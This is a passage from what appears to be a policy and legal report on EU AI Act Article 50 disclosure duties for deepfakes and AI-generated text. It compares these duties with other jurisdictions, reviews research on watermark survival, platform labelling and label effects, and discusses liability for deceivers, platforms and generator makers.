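A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Deployers can't satisfy Article 50(4) by relying on the provider's watermark, because people have to be able to see or hear the notice without any software.

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and easy to tell apart from everything around it, to reach people no later than their first exposure, and to meet existing accessibility rules. First exposure counts separately for each person, so a live video that people join halfway through needs more than a notice at the beginning. A sentence in the terms of use doesn't count, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a notice only in the closing credits doesn't either. For the machine-readable mark, the Commission takes first exposure to be the moment someone chooses to check the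 file.

Text needs a notice if AI wrote or altered it and somebody published it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. An AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page qualifies, while a fantasy novel doesn't. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include checking the facts, so running a spellchecker isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if the newsroom puts the article through AI again after the editor has approved it and the substance changes. There is no such exception for deepfakes, so a newspaper that publishes an interview in a cloned voice must label it even if an editor has reviewed it.

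When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the Act still requires the deployer to disclose that the work contains AI-made material, but lets them do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. This partly answers Judge Mendez's objection to California's compulsory label. Because the work's nature must be "evident", a work whose satire some viewers might miss gets no relief. The full notice also applies to a clip that is partly informative and partly creative. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, observed in June that nobody had given detailed guidance on what the lighter notice should look like.

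Police and other authorities don't have to disclose a deepfake or AI-written text if the law authorises the use for fighting crime.

### Private people and criminals

The exemption for personal use covers a lot of political material. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it applies even to someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. It does not apply if the person regularly makes money from this or does it as part of a job, trade or freelance work. A man who posts a fake confession by the candidate to 100,000 followers does not have to include a notice if posting is his hobby, but he probably does if the account earns advertising revenue every month.

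The Commission's stricter May draft would have required labels on privately made content that "can influence political opinion" once somebody shared it on a social platform, according to heise online's *AI Transparency*. The final guidelines instead list deepfakes that individuals spread on social media as an example of exempt use. The Act contains no special rule for political hobbyists, so the final version is easier to defend legally, even if addressing 100,000 strangers is an odd example of a "purely personal" activity. Other laws, such as defamation law, still apply to the hobbyist.

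It is less certain whether a criminal can claim the exemption. The think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, cites the view that a crime is never purely personal, even if the criminal gains nothing, and asks the Commission to confirm it. The guidelines' passage on personal use doesn't mention crime. A professional fraudster would lose the exemption anyway, because he profits regularly. Either way, a man about to steal $40,000 won't disclose that AI made the recording. If he is caught, Article 50 can at most add a fine to his sentence for fraud.

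### The candidate's clip under Article 50

Suppose the candidate is running for mayor of an EU city, and someone generated the clip after the rules took effect, using a voice-cloning site that the rules cover.

| Use | What the voice-cloning company owes | What the user of the clip owes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer call | A machine-readable mark | Probably a spoken notice, which no fraudster will give |
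| Attack advertisement | A machine-readable mark | A full notice from a campaign or agency, nothing from a supporter acting privately |
| Puppet parody | A machine-readable mark | A light notice, or none if no foreseeable listener would be fooled |
| Film dubbing | A machine-readable mark | A light notice, despite her consent |

The company has the same duty to mark a clip whatever the clip is for. The mark is of little use to the clerk, who has no file to check. She would be better protected if the fraudster had used an AI agent that could hold a conversation, because Article 50(1) separately requires the provider of such an agent to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI.

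Who must disclose the use of AI in the attack advertisement, if anyone, depends on who the rival's supporters are, even though voters see the same clip in every case. If the campaign runs the advertisement, it is the deployer, and its duty covers volunteers who work under its authority. If it hires an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer instead. A supporter who makes the same advertisement at home in their own time and posts it unpaid has no duty to disclose.

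The puppet sketch is a borderline case. It may not contain a deepfake, because a foreseeable audience that expects nothing authentic from a puppet in a burglar's mask won't be deceived. But the voice is a convincing copy of hers, and in one of its examples the Commission treats a doctored picture of a politician in an obviously humorous scene as a deepfake that needs the lighter notice. The cautious choice would be to put a notice in the programme's opening titles.

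The film-maker has to disclose too, because audiences would otherwise assume that the candidate had performed the lines herself. Her written consent may protect the film-maker against claims over the use of her voice, but without disclosure audiences still wouldn't know that she hadn't performed them.

A social media platform or broadcaster that only carries the advertisement is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but they don't breach Article 50 if they show an unlabelled deepfake. Separately, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. One measure they can choose is to label deceptive media prominently, including fakes made without AI.

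The rules can also reach deployers outside Europe. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns American businesses that, in the Commission's view, posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet may trigger the rules even if the post isn't aimed at Europeans. Taken literally, that could include a deepfake attack ad in a Californian mayoral race, although a European regulator seems unlikely to pursue one.

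### What signatories promise

Article 50 doesn't specify the technical methods. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), which the Commission published on 10 June. Independent experts wrote the code, which has one part for providers and another for deployers. An organisation can sign either or both.

Providers who sign generally promise two layers of marking for images, audio and video. The first is metadata, a record attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is a watermark embedded in the content that people can't perceive. The drafters chose two layers because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

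Signatories must also offer a free detector, though a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who run very large numbers of checks. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a signal in the file that shows which detector to use. Otherwise a journalist with a suspicious clip would have to try each company's detector.

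Before release, they test whether the marks survive compression, cropping, re-recording from a loudspeaker, and attempts to remove them. They also promise not to sell tools for stripping the marks and to forbid customers from removing metadata. For open-source systems, mentioning good practice in the documentation is enough. A tool that runs on the user's own computer may not be able to keep its signing key secure. Bontcheva and colleagues accept both limits.

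Signatory deployers promise to use an icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. On a video, the icon or label appears at the beginning, again after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake starts with a short spoken disclaimer. On the candidate's 30-second clip, the disclaimer might take three seconds, which would be little burden for a campaign that wanted to be honest. Signatories may replace the disclaimer with a distinctive sound if they teach the public what it means.

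The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged the voluntary Code adequate. A signatory can use it to show compliance, but a regulator can still investigate whether the company does what it promised. Non-signatories have extra paperwork because they must show that their own methods are good enough. The guidelines suggest that they compare those methods with the Code, measure by measure.

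About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The European Commission's September list had 95 signatories for the providers' part and 192 for the deployers' part. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Resemble.ai, which sells voice cloning. ElevenLabs, whose website produced the fake Biden voice, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, didn't seem to be on the list. Article 50 still binds both companies for systems they offer in the EU, and ElevenLabs may have its own way of complying. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) names ElevenLabs as a partner in Google's work on transparency across platforms.

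Some of the largest signatories were already doing part of this. Google has its own watermark, SynthID, and Meta announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024, as Reinisch (2026) notes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. For companies like these, the Code mainly adds a promise to provide a public detector that works with other companies' detectors. A two-person start-up has more to build, though it can use another firm's marks and detectors.

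### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 doesn't require a mark or label on an image, recording or video generated before 2 August 2026, even if a campaign first uses it in 2027. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts instead. A dishonest campaign could easily claim that a newer clip was generated before the cutoff. A signed and time-stamped record in the file could disprove that claim, if the file still contains it.

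A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. The lower maximum protects small developers from ruin, which was one of Howard's worries about rules on developers, but it is also a weak deterrent for a small voice-cloning site that makes money by not questioning its customers.

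National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles some cases, mainly those involving systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone can complain, so the candidate could report an unlabelled advertisement. However, any fine would go to public funds, and Article 50 gives her no compensation.

It isn't clear whether any authority has fined anyone under Article 50 yet. Authorities have had only four months to receive a complaint, investigate it and decide, and the marking duty is only days old for generators that were on the market before August. Garina expected much to depend on how strictly the authorities interpret the rules. There are 27 member states, so the first few decisions may not agree.

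### A rule on use combined with a rule on tools

The disclosure duty is use-based regulation. The voice-cloning site can keep making the clip, and the user's duty depends on who publishes it and in what setting. But the duty does not depend closely on whether anyone is deceived. A film-maker who has the candidate's consent and no intent to deceive must disclose, while a private citizen who lies to 100,000 people need not. In many cases, the duty depends on whether the person acts professionally. The rule is therefore easier to apply than a test of intent, but it does not cover some of the people most likely to deceive.

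The marking duty is capability-based regulation because it is a design requirement that applies from the day a company offers a generator. Unlike the Act's separate ban on nudification tools, it does not remove any capability, so all four versions of the candidate's clip can still be made.

People who want the law to leave generation alone could reasonably accept the marking duty, since it doesn't require a provider to judge what a customer intends. Arguably, a rule on deceptive use even needs some help from the provider. If a dishonest campaign uses an ordinary hosted service and leaves off the notice, the file may still carry a watermark that the campaign didn't know about and that a platform or a reporter could find.

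Ball's objection about open models is harder to answer. The EU's rule allows for some marks failing, and whether it is worth the expense will depend on how often they do. For privacy reasons, the Commission says that marks should record how content was made and not who made it. Even a perfect watermark could therefore help the candidate prove that the confession is fake, but it wouldn't lead her to the person responsible.

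### China, India and California

Other governments also require marks or labels, but they differ on what a platform must do when there isn't one.

| Place | Who must mark or label | What happens to unlabelled content |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers mark; professional deployers disclose | Whoever failed to mark or label may be fined; Article 50 puts no duty on the platform |
| China, since September 2025 | Generation services mark and label; users declare AI content when they post it; platforms add labels | Platforms look for traces of AI and label it as suspected AI content |
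| India, since February 2026 | Services that create synthetic media mark and label it; users of large platforms declare it, and the platforms check | A platform that knowingly lets it through can lose its legal protection for users' posts |
| California, under its AI Transparency Act | Generators with more than a million monthly users mark images, audio and video, and offer users a visible label | Nothing happens to the content, but the provider can face civil penalties |

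California's law is the closest to Article 50(2), and a 2025 amendment gave it the same starting date, 2 August 2026. The law doesn't cover text or small generators, and it doesn't require people who post deepfakes to disclose anything. From 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users the origin data in a file, but this doesn't help with files that have no such data.

Suppose a private supporter makes the attack advertisement with a downloaded model, so it has no mark, and posts it without disclosing the use of AI. In the EU, the supporter is exempt and the platform has no duty under Article 50. California's AI Transparency Act doesn't apply to the supporter either. China and India both require the supporter to declare the clip as synthetic, and if the supporter doesn't, large platforms in both countries are supposed to look for signs of AI themselves.

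The Chinese and Indian rules therefore cover the case that the EU's rule misses, but only by having platforms guess about unmarked files. Bontcheva and colleagues made such detection optional because they didn't consider it mature enough. A wrong guess can also do harm. If a platform labels a genuine recording of a corrupt mayor as suspected AI content, the mayor can cite the label to deny that the recording is real.

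## What marks and labels achieve

A disclosure rule reduces deception only if the AI tool marks the clip, the mark survives until the clip reaches a platform, the platform reads the mark and shows a label, and a viewer notices the label and believes the clip less. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 41 percent of clips would get through all four.

Researchers have tested most of the steps, mainly with pictures and video. They did this work before 2 December 2026, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to generators already on the market. Marks and labels may work better or worse on voice clones.

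### Whether marks survive

The marking of AI output is still limited but growing, and most common for images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether marks survive posting on social media. On 21 September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable signal before posting. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the signals were gone. Those that survived were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read, such as Google's SynthID watermark. This supports the decision in the EU's voluntary code to ask for a watermark as well as metadata. The messaging app WhatsApp also strips metadata by default.

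Nobody in that test tried to hide anything. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. It found detectors for six of the companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

### Whether platforms show a label

Indicator has also audited the platforms, by putting 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In October 2025 it reported that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. In March 2026 it repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and the results were again inconsistent. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

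In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The test was small and used different tools from Indicator's audit earlier in the year, but the results suggest progress, especially for Instagram, which had labelled only 14 percent of Indicator's uploads. Every platform labelled the files from Google's Gemini, but YouTube missed the one OpenAI video.

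These uploads were easy cases because the researchers left the marks intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 ordinary posts in late August. Most came from searches on news and politics, with subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and the rest from searches for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Researchers examined a random sample of 500 by hand, using the European Commission's July guidelines to decide what counted as a deepfake. Among the 400 posts in the sample from the news and politics searches, they found 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

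The true rate could be lower still, since the researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts they had judged authentic or unclear carried an AI label. They also assessed only the pictures, because audio is hard to assess consistently across languages, so the audit would have missed a genuine video of a candidate with a cloned voice laid over it.

Platforms labelled AI content far more often when the person posting it had used a term like "madewithai". People who announce that they used AI may be more likely to tick the disclosure box and less likely to strip out a mark. Viewers may not see a label even when a platform applies one. Instagram showed only 60 percent of its labels directly on the post and put the rest in the description, which takes a click or two to open.

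### Whether people or software can tell without a mark

People used to be little better than chance at spotting deepfake videos. In a British experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 21.6 percent of participants picked the fake out of five videos (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*). Guessing would have given 20 percent.

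A newer experiment on speech is closer to the call in the running example. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 American listeners judge 20 clips, of which five were authentic, five fully synthetic and ten a mixture. Listeners marked every stretch that sounded artificial. They marked only 8.3 percent of the speech in the fully synthetic clips, compared with 3.6 percent in the authentic ones. When the researchers pooled the markings to classify each clip, they got four of the five authentic clips right but classified all five fully synthetic ones as partly synthetic. The pooled classifications were right for 60 percent of all clips, while listeners' average confidence was 71.5 percent.

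The scoring was strict: a clip counted as fully synthetic only if the markings covered more than 70 percent of it. A listener who noticed and marked only one odd word might still have refused to send money. But these listeners knew they were looking for fakes and could replay each clip as often as they liked. The clerk in the campaign's accounts office hears the candidate once, over the phone, with no reason to be suspicious. Knowing the candidate's voice might help her, but it is also the reason a fraudster clones it.

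For a random half of the clips, Erscoi and Kinnunen also told listeners that the audio came "from a verified source". This had no overall effect on how well listeners spotted synthetic speech.

Software does better in the laboratory, but Gazis and colleagues call its weak performance on unfamiliar generators the field's central open problem. Compression also changes the traces that detectors look for. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, detectors raise false alarms on compressed, badly lit phone footage, the kind people tend to record at political rallies.

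### What labels do to belief

Labels make people slightly more sceptical. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images, with or without a label. The labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

The wording mattered more for sharing. A plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. In the first experiment, labels describing the image as manipulated or false reduced people's stated willingness to share. This weakens the case for the EU's standard icon, which shows only that AI was involved. A label warning that a post could mislead might work better, but somebody would have to decide which posts deserve it, and American courts distrust laws that require that kind of judgement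 about political speech.

Labeling an argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, and the messages were about as persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, because the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A fabricated confession, however, is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake.

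People continue to rely on fabricated confessions even after a warning that they are fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a deepfake of a secretly filmed official admitting to taking a bribe, and in the third, one of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

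In the second experiment, 86.5 percent of those who saw the fake without a warning thought the official was guilty because of the video. A specific warning cut that to 47.1 percent. But in each experiment, between 45 and 54 percent of those who had seen a warning and said the video was fake still judged the person guilty because of what it showed.

The official and the influencer were both fictional, which may have inflated these figures. Viewers may treat an invented character's confession as part of the plot, even after learning that the footage is fake. But PsyPost describes a similar result for politicians. In a study in the United States and the Netherlands, viewers largely saw through the deepfakes, but the politicians' reputations still suffered. Making the warning stronger isn't easy either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a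 witness accusing someone of a crime, and found that the warning was no more effective when the witness was also discredited.

### Side effects on everything else

Research on fact-checking found years ago that when only some false items carry a warning, the others seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this "implied truth effect" persists even after people have had the labelling policy explained to them. Labels can also make people doubt the content that carries them. In experiments, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even when they were true or written by a human. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed this loss of credibility for text in a representative sample of British adults, but found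 few wider effects.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), the most informative experiment since then, tested both side effects at once. In it, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

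Participants treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But they also became worse at recognising true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling truth from falsehood. On a scale where zero means guessing, they scored 0.41, against 0.47 without labels.

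This result depends partly on the design. Because AI images were as likely to accompany true claims as false ones, the label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and anyone who relied on it would make mistakes. If most AI images in a real feed were deceptive, relying on the label would help.

The extra trust people place in unlabelled human-made images is a problem regardless of how many AI images deceive. During India's 2024 election, somebody cut a genuine recording of a minister's speech to reverse its meaning. Darapaneni and colleagues think that clip, which involved no AI, had more effect than the synthetic clips. It would never have carried an AI label, so viewers used to seeing labels might have trusted it more.

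### A thousand items

The absence of a label means little, as a hypothetical feed of 1,000 items shows. People who mean no harm made 150 of the items with AI, and platforms label 90 percent of those. Another 50 are deceptive, and platforms label only 10 percent of them because their makers avoid marks. The other 800 are authentic.

| | All items | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless synthetic | 150 | 135 | 15 |
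| Deceptive | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Authentic | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |
| Share that is deceptive | 5% | 3.6% | 5.2% |

Before labelling, a randomly chosen item had a 5 percent chance of being deceptive. Among unlabelled items, the chance is now 5.2 percent. The labels are mostly on honest material, so the risk among the rest has barely changed, and viewers would be wrong to trust unlabelled items more than before. They would also be wrong to distrust labelled items, which are less likely to be deceptive.

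Labelling reduces the share of deceptive items among the unlabelled ones only if platforms label deceptive items at a higher rate than items in general, which is about 14 percent here. This is more likely if the tools that deceivers use add marks by default and many deceivers don't know to remove them or don't bother. The next table changes only the deceptive items.

| Situation | Deceptive items labelled | Share of unlabelled items that is deceptive |
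|---|---|---|
| Deceivers avoid marks | 5 of 50 | 5.2% |
| Platforms label a third, as with the deepfakes in the 2026 audit | 16 of 50 | 4.0% |
| Tools mark by default, 40 deceivers leave the marks in, and platforms label 61% of those | 24 of 50 | 3.1% |
| Tools mark by default, and platforms label deceptive items as often as harmless ones | 45 of 50 | 0.6% |

Default marking could therefore greatly reduce the risk. But the last row is optimistic, because once labels expose deceivers, the more determined ones have a reason to switch to an open-weight model that adds no mark.

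During Canada's 2025 election, deepfakes made up 6.45 percent of 27,306 posts on left-leaning X accounts, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). Accounts that posted only a few deepfakes mostly meant no harm, while several of those that posted the most mainly shared defamation or conspiracy theories.

A platform could also run a detector on the unlabelled items. Suppose it catches 90 percent of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5 percent of authentic ones. In the first situation, it would find about 40 of the 45 deceptive items, and the deceptive share of the remaining items would fall to 0.6 percent. Most marking schemes could not do as well, but the detector would also flag 40 authentic items as AI. The people who posted them may have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and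 Vimeo, that let people appeal when a platform mislabels human work. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels applied by its own detection system.

### Denying a real recording

In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tried to exploit the liar's dividend by claiming that a damaging recording of him was AI-generated and pointing out that anyone could get samples of his voice. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), people trusted his denial less than they trusted an actual deepfake from Sudan, and were less certain what to think of the denial.

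A false warning from a platform may do more damage than a politician's denial. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real video of the bribe confession was a deepfake, the share who thought the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. In the influencer experiment, the drop was smaller, from 83.3 to 78.9 percent. Even a vague reminder that deepfakes exist made people less sure of guilt after watching the real bribe video, although they were no more likely to call the video fake. The researchers recommend that platforms avoid such general warnings.

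Darapaneni and colleagues model how much room there is for denial. A voter sees a recording that has no signature from the device that made it and that has passed a detector. The probability that it is genuine is

(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature nobody can forge, s is the share of synthetic recordings the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags. The liar's dividend is 100 percent minus this probability.

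Suppose nobody signs recordings, and a detector catches 70 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If one recording in ten is synthetic, a recording that the detector does not flag is 97 percent likely to be genuine. If three in ten are synthetic, that likelihood falls to 88 percent, but a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes would raise it to 96 percent.

If 90 percent of genuine recordings carry a signature, a recording without one becomes less credible. When three in ten recordings are synthetic and the better detector is used, the credibility of an unsigned recording drops from 96 to 69 percent, because most genuine recordings would have been signed. Darapaneni and colleagues consider this drop an intended effect of signing, since it gives everyone a reason to sign. Widespread signing protects press photographers, but it makes people who can't sign easier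 to dismiss. For example, a waiter might record the mayoral candidate really asking for campaign money to be hidden. If his phone is too old to sign the recording, or he removes the metadata to protect himself, the candidate can point to the missing signature.

In the model, voters weigh evidence like statisticians. Darapaneni and colleagues doubt that real voters do, citing research in which false news mostly reached people who already agreed with it. They think the main harm is that people get an excuse to disbelieve what they'd rather not believe. The model also depends on signatures reaching the voter. As long as platforms strip most signatures, a missing one is weak evidence of anything, and a fair-minded voter shouldn't count it against the waiter.

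### Who benefits from disclosure

Disclosure works best for people who want to be honest. The film-maker who dubbed the candidate's cameo can tell audiences that she didn't speak the lines, and can use a standard mark instead of inventing a notice. But half of the focus group participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* said they would think less of content with an AI label, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement. Giving a reason for using AI can soften the effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. They still trusted the outlet less than if it had used photographs.

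Marks can also help investigators. If only one company's tool adds a particular watermark, investigators who find it know which company to ask for account records, even if the watermark doesn't name the user. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding user-identifying information in the output. That would make it easier to find the maker of the attack advertisement, but also an anonymous dissident who makes a satirical video.

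A mark is more useful to a court than to people scrolling through a feed, because a court has time to examine one file and hear experts. A voice-cloning company's watermark in the attack advertisement would be strong evidence for the candidate, but its absence would prove very little.

A signed recording is also useful evidence, within limits. The main industry standard, C2PA, records how a file was made and who edited it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that this does not show that the content is true. A camera will also sign footage of a staged event.

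Signatures could be most valuable where a defendant gains from delay. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who says somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may force months of argument between experts and weaken the evidence. A signature made at the moment of recording, with a complete history of the file since then, would leave him much less to dispute.

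## When the deceiver cannot be found or cannot pay

Fraud and defamation law threaten liars with having to pay, which means little to people who expect never to pay. If someone would gain an amount g from a deception, the threat of a lawsuit deters them only if

p × min(D, A) > g

Here p is the chance that a court will hold the deceiver liable, D is the damages it would order, and A is the value of the assets within its reach. The formula uses the smaller of D and A because a plaintiff can't collect more than those assets are worth. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant who can't pay the damages a court would order.

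Suppose the fraudster who played the cloned voice to the clerk clears $20,000 after paying his accomplices. He has cheated other people too, so a court would order $500,000 in damages, but he owns only $30,000 that it could seize. If he has a 5 percent chance of being held liable, his expected cost is 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500, which is much less than the $20,000 he gains.

| What changes | Expected cost | Is $20,000 still worth it? |
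|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% × $30,000 = $1,500 | Yes |
| Damages triple to $1.5 million | 5% × $30,000 = $1,500 | Yes |
| He is ten times as likely to be held liable | 50% × $30,000 = $15,000 | Yes |
| He has $500,000 within reach | 5% × $500,000 = $25,000 | No |

Higher damages make no difference to the deceiver, because he already couldn't pay the lower ones. He has $30,000 to lose, so the fraud stays profitable unless his chance of being held liable is more than two in three.

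These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out important things. Prison can frighten people who have no money, although the chance of going there may be just as small. The gain from the attack advertisement is an election, which is hard to price. But a campaign that commissions such an advertisement has a bank account and a known address, so a lawsuit threatens it far more than the fraudster. A also depends on how hard it is to collect the money, as Steve Kramer's refusal to pay the penalties for the fake Biden calls shows.

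One way to raise p is to keep better records. Truong would leave existing reputation law unchanged, but would require AI companies by regulation to store users' prompts and attach watermarks and metadata to the output, so that victims could find out whom to sue. This would work best against people with something to lose. In the table, even a tenfold rise in p wouldn't stop the fraudster, and if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, there would be no stored prompts to find.

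### Lawsuits or rules in advance

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or through rules that apply in advance.

- **Knowledge.** If the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, liability works better, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
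- **Ability to pay.** If they couldn't pay for the harm they might do, liability deters them too little and advance rules have the advantage.
- **The chance of a suit.** Advance rules also have the advantage if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or is hard to trace.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts usually have work to do only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful people as well as careless ones.

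Shavell suggested that existing law roughly follows this pattern. It leaves ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

There are reasons both to leave deceptive media to the courts and to regulate them. The fraudster knows better than any regulator what he means to do with a clip, and relying on the courts spares comedians and film-makers any paperwork. But the fraudster can't pay damages and will probably never be sued.

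An advance rule addressed to the fraudster would achieve nothing either, because regulators can't inspect someone whose plans they don't know about the way they can inspect a chemical plant before it leaks. The rule has to apply to someone easier to find, such as the bank, the telephone carrier, the platform or the toolmaker. The same four considerations must then be weighed again for that company. A voice-cloning company, for example, knows more than a regulator about how people misuse its product, which favours liability, but it may be too small to pay for the harm.

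In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone. The regulator doesn't know enough to set the right standard for everyone, and liability is too weak when defendants may escape suit or be unable to pay. For voice cloning, a legislature could require every commercial service to keep account records and leave courts to decide whether a particular company should have done more.

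### Platforms and the words of others

Platforms are easier to find than fraudsters, and the largest could pay almost any award. But Section 230 protects them from most suits over what their users post. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied that protection even when the platform knew about the post. If the candidate sends a platform proof that the attack advertisement is fake and the platform does nothing, she still can't sue it for defamation. Section 230 also defeated AB 2655, a California law that set a deadline for platforms to remove election deepfakes.

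Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, law professors who wrote an influential 2019 article on deepfakes, thought that platform liability might be the most effective remedy but that Section 230 barred it. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky agree in *Deepfake Liability* (2026) and don't expect Congress to change the statute soon.

The company's position is different when its own model writes the content. If a chatbot invents an accusation that no user supplied, the company can't attribute it to another author. Two other law professors, Volokh and Bambauer, argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. In March 2026 a federal court in California moved toward that view in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026), lawyers at the firm Katten, write that platforms may lose their protection for advertising made with their own generative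 tools if other courts follow the decision. But the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the decision also doesn't bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

A cloned voice falls between a user's post and a statement a chatbot made up, because the fraudster wrote the script and the model supplied the voice. Since *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), many courts have denied protection to services that contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The voice-cloning company would argue that the lie is in the script. The campaign would answer that the clerk would never have sent $40,000 if a stranger had read her the same script in his own voice. The campaign has the stronger argument, since the false identity makes the call a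 fraud, but courts have not settled the point.

If a company loses Section 230 protection, the victim can take it to court, but she still has to prove that the company did something wrong.

### Generators as defective products

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose that victims sue the maker of the generator under product liability law. Their main concern is sexual deepfakes, but much of their reasoning applies to any generator. They reject suits against users because there are too many users, and most are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. The makers earn money from the generators, know about the misuse and can change the design.

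The relevant kind of product defect in American law is a design defect, where the factory made the product as intended but the plan itself was unsafe. Courts often apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost.

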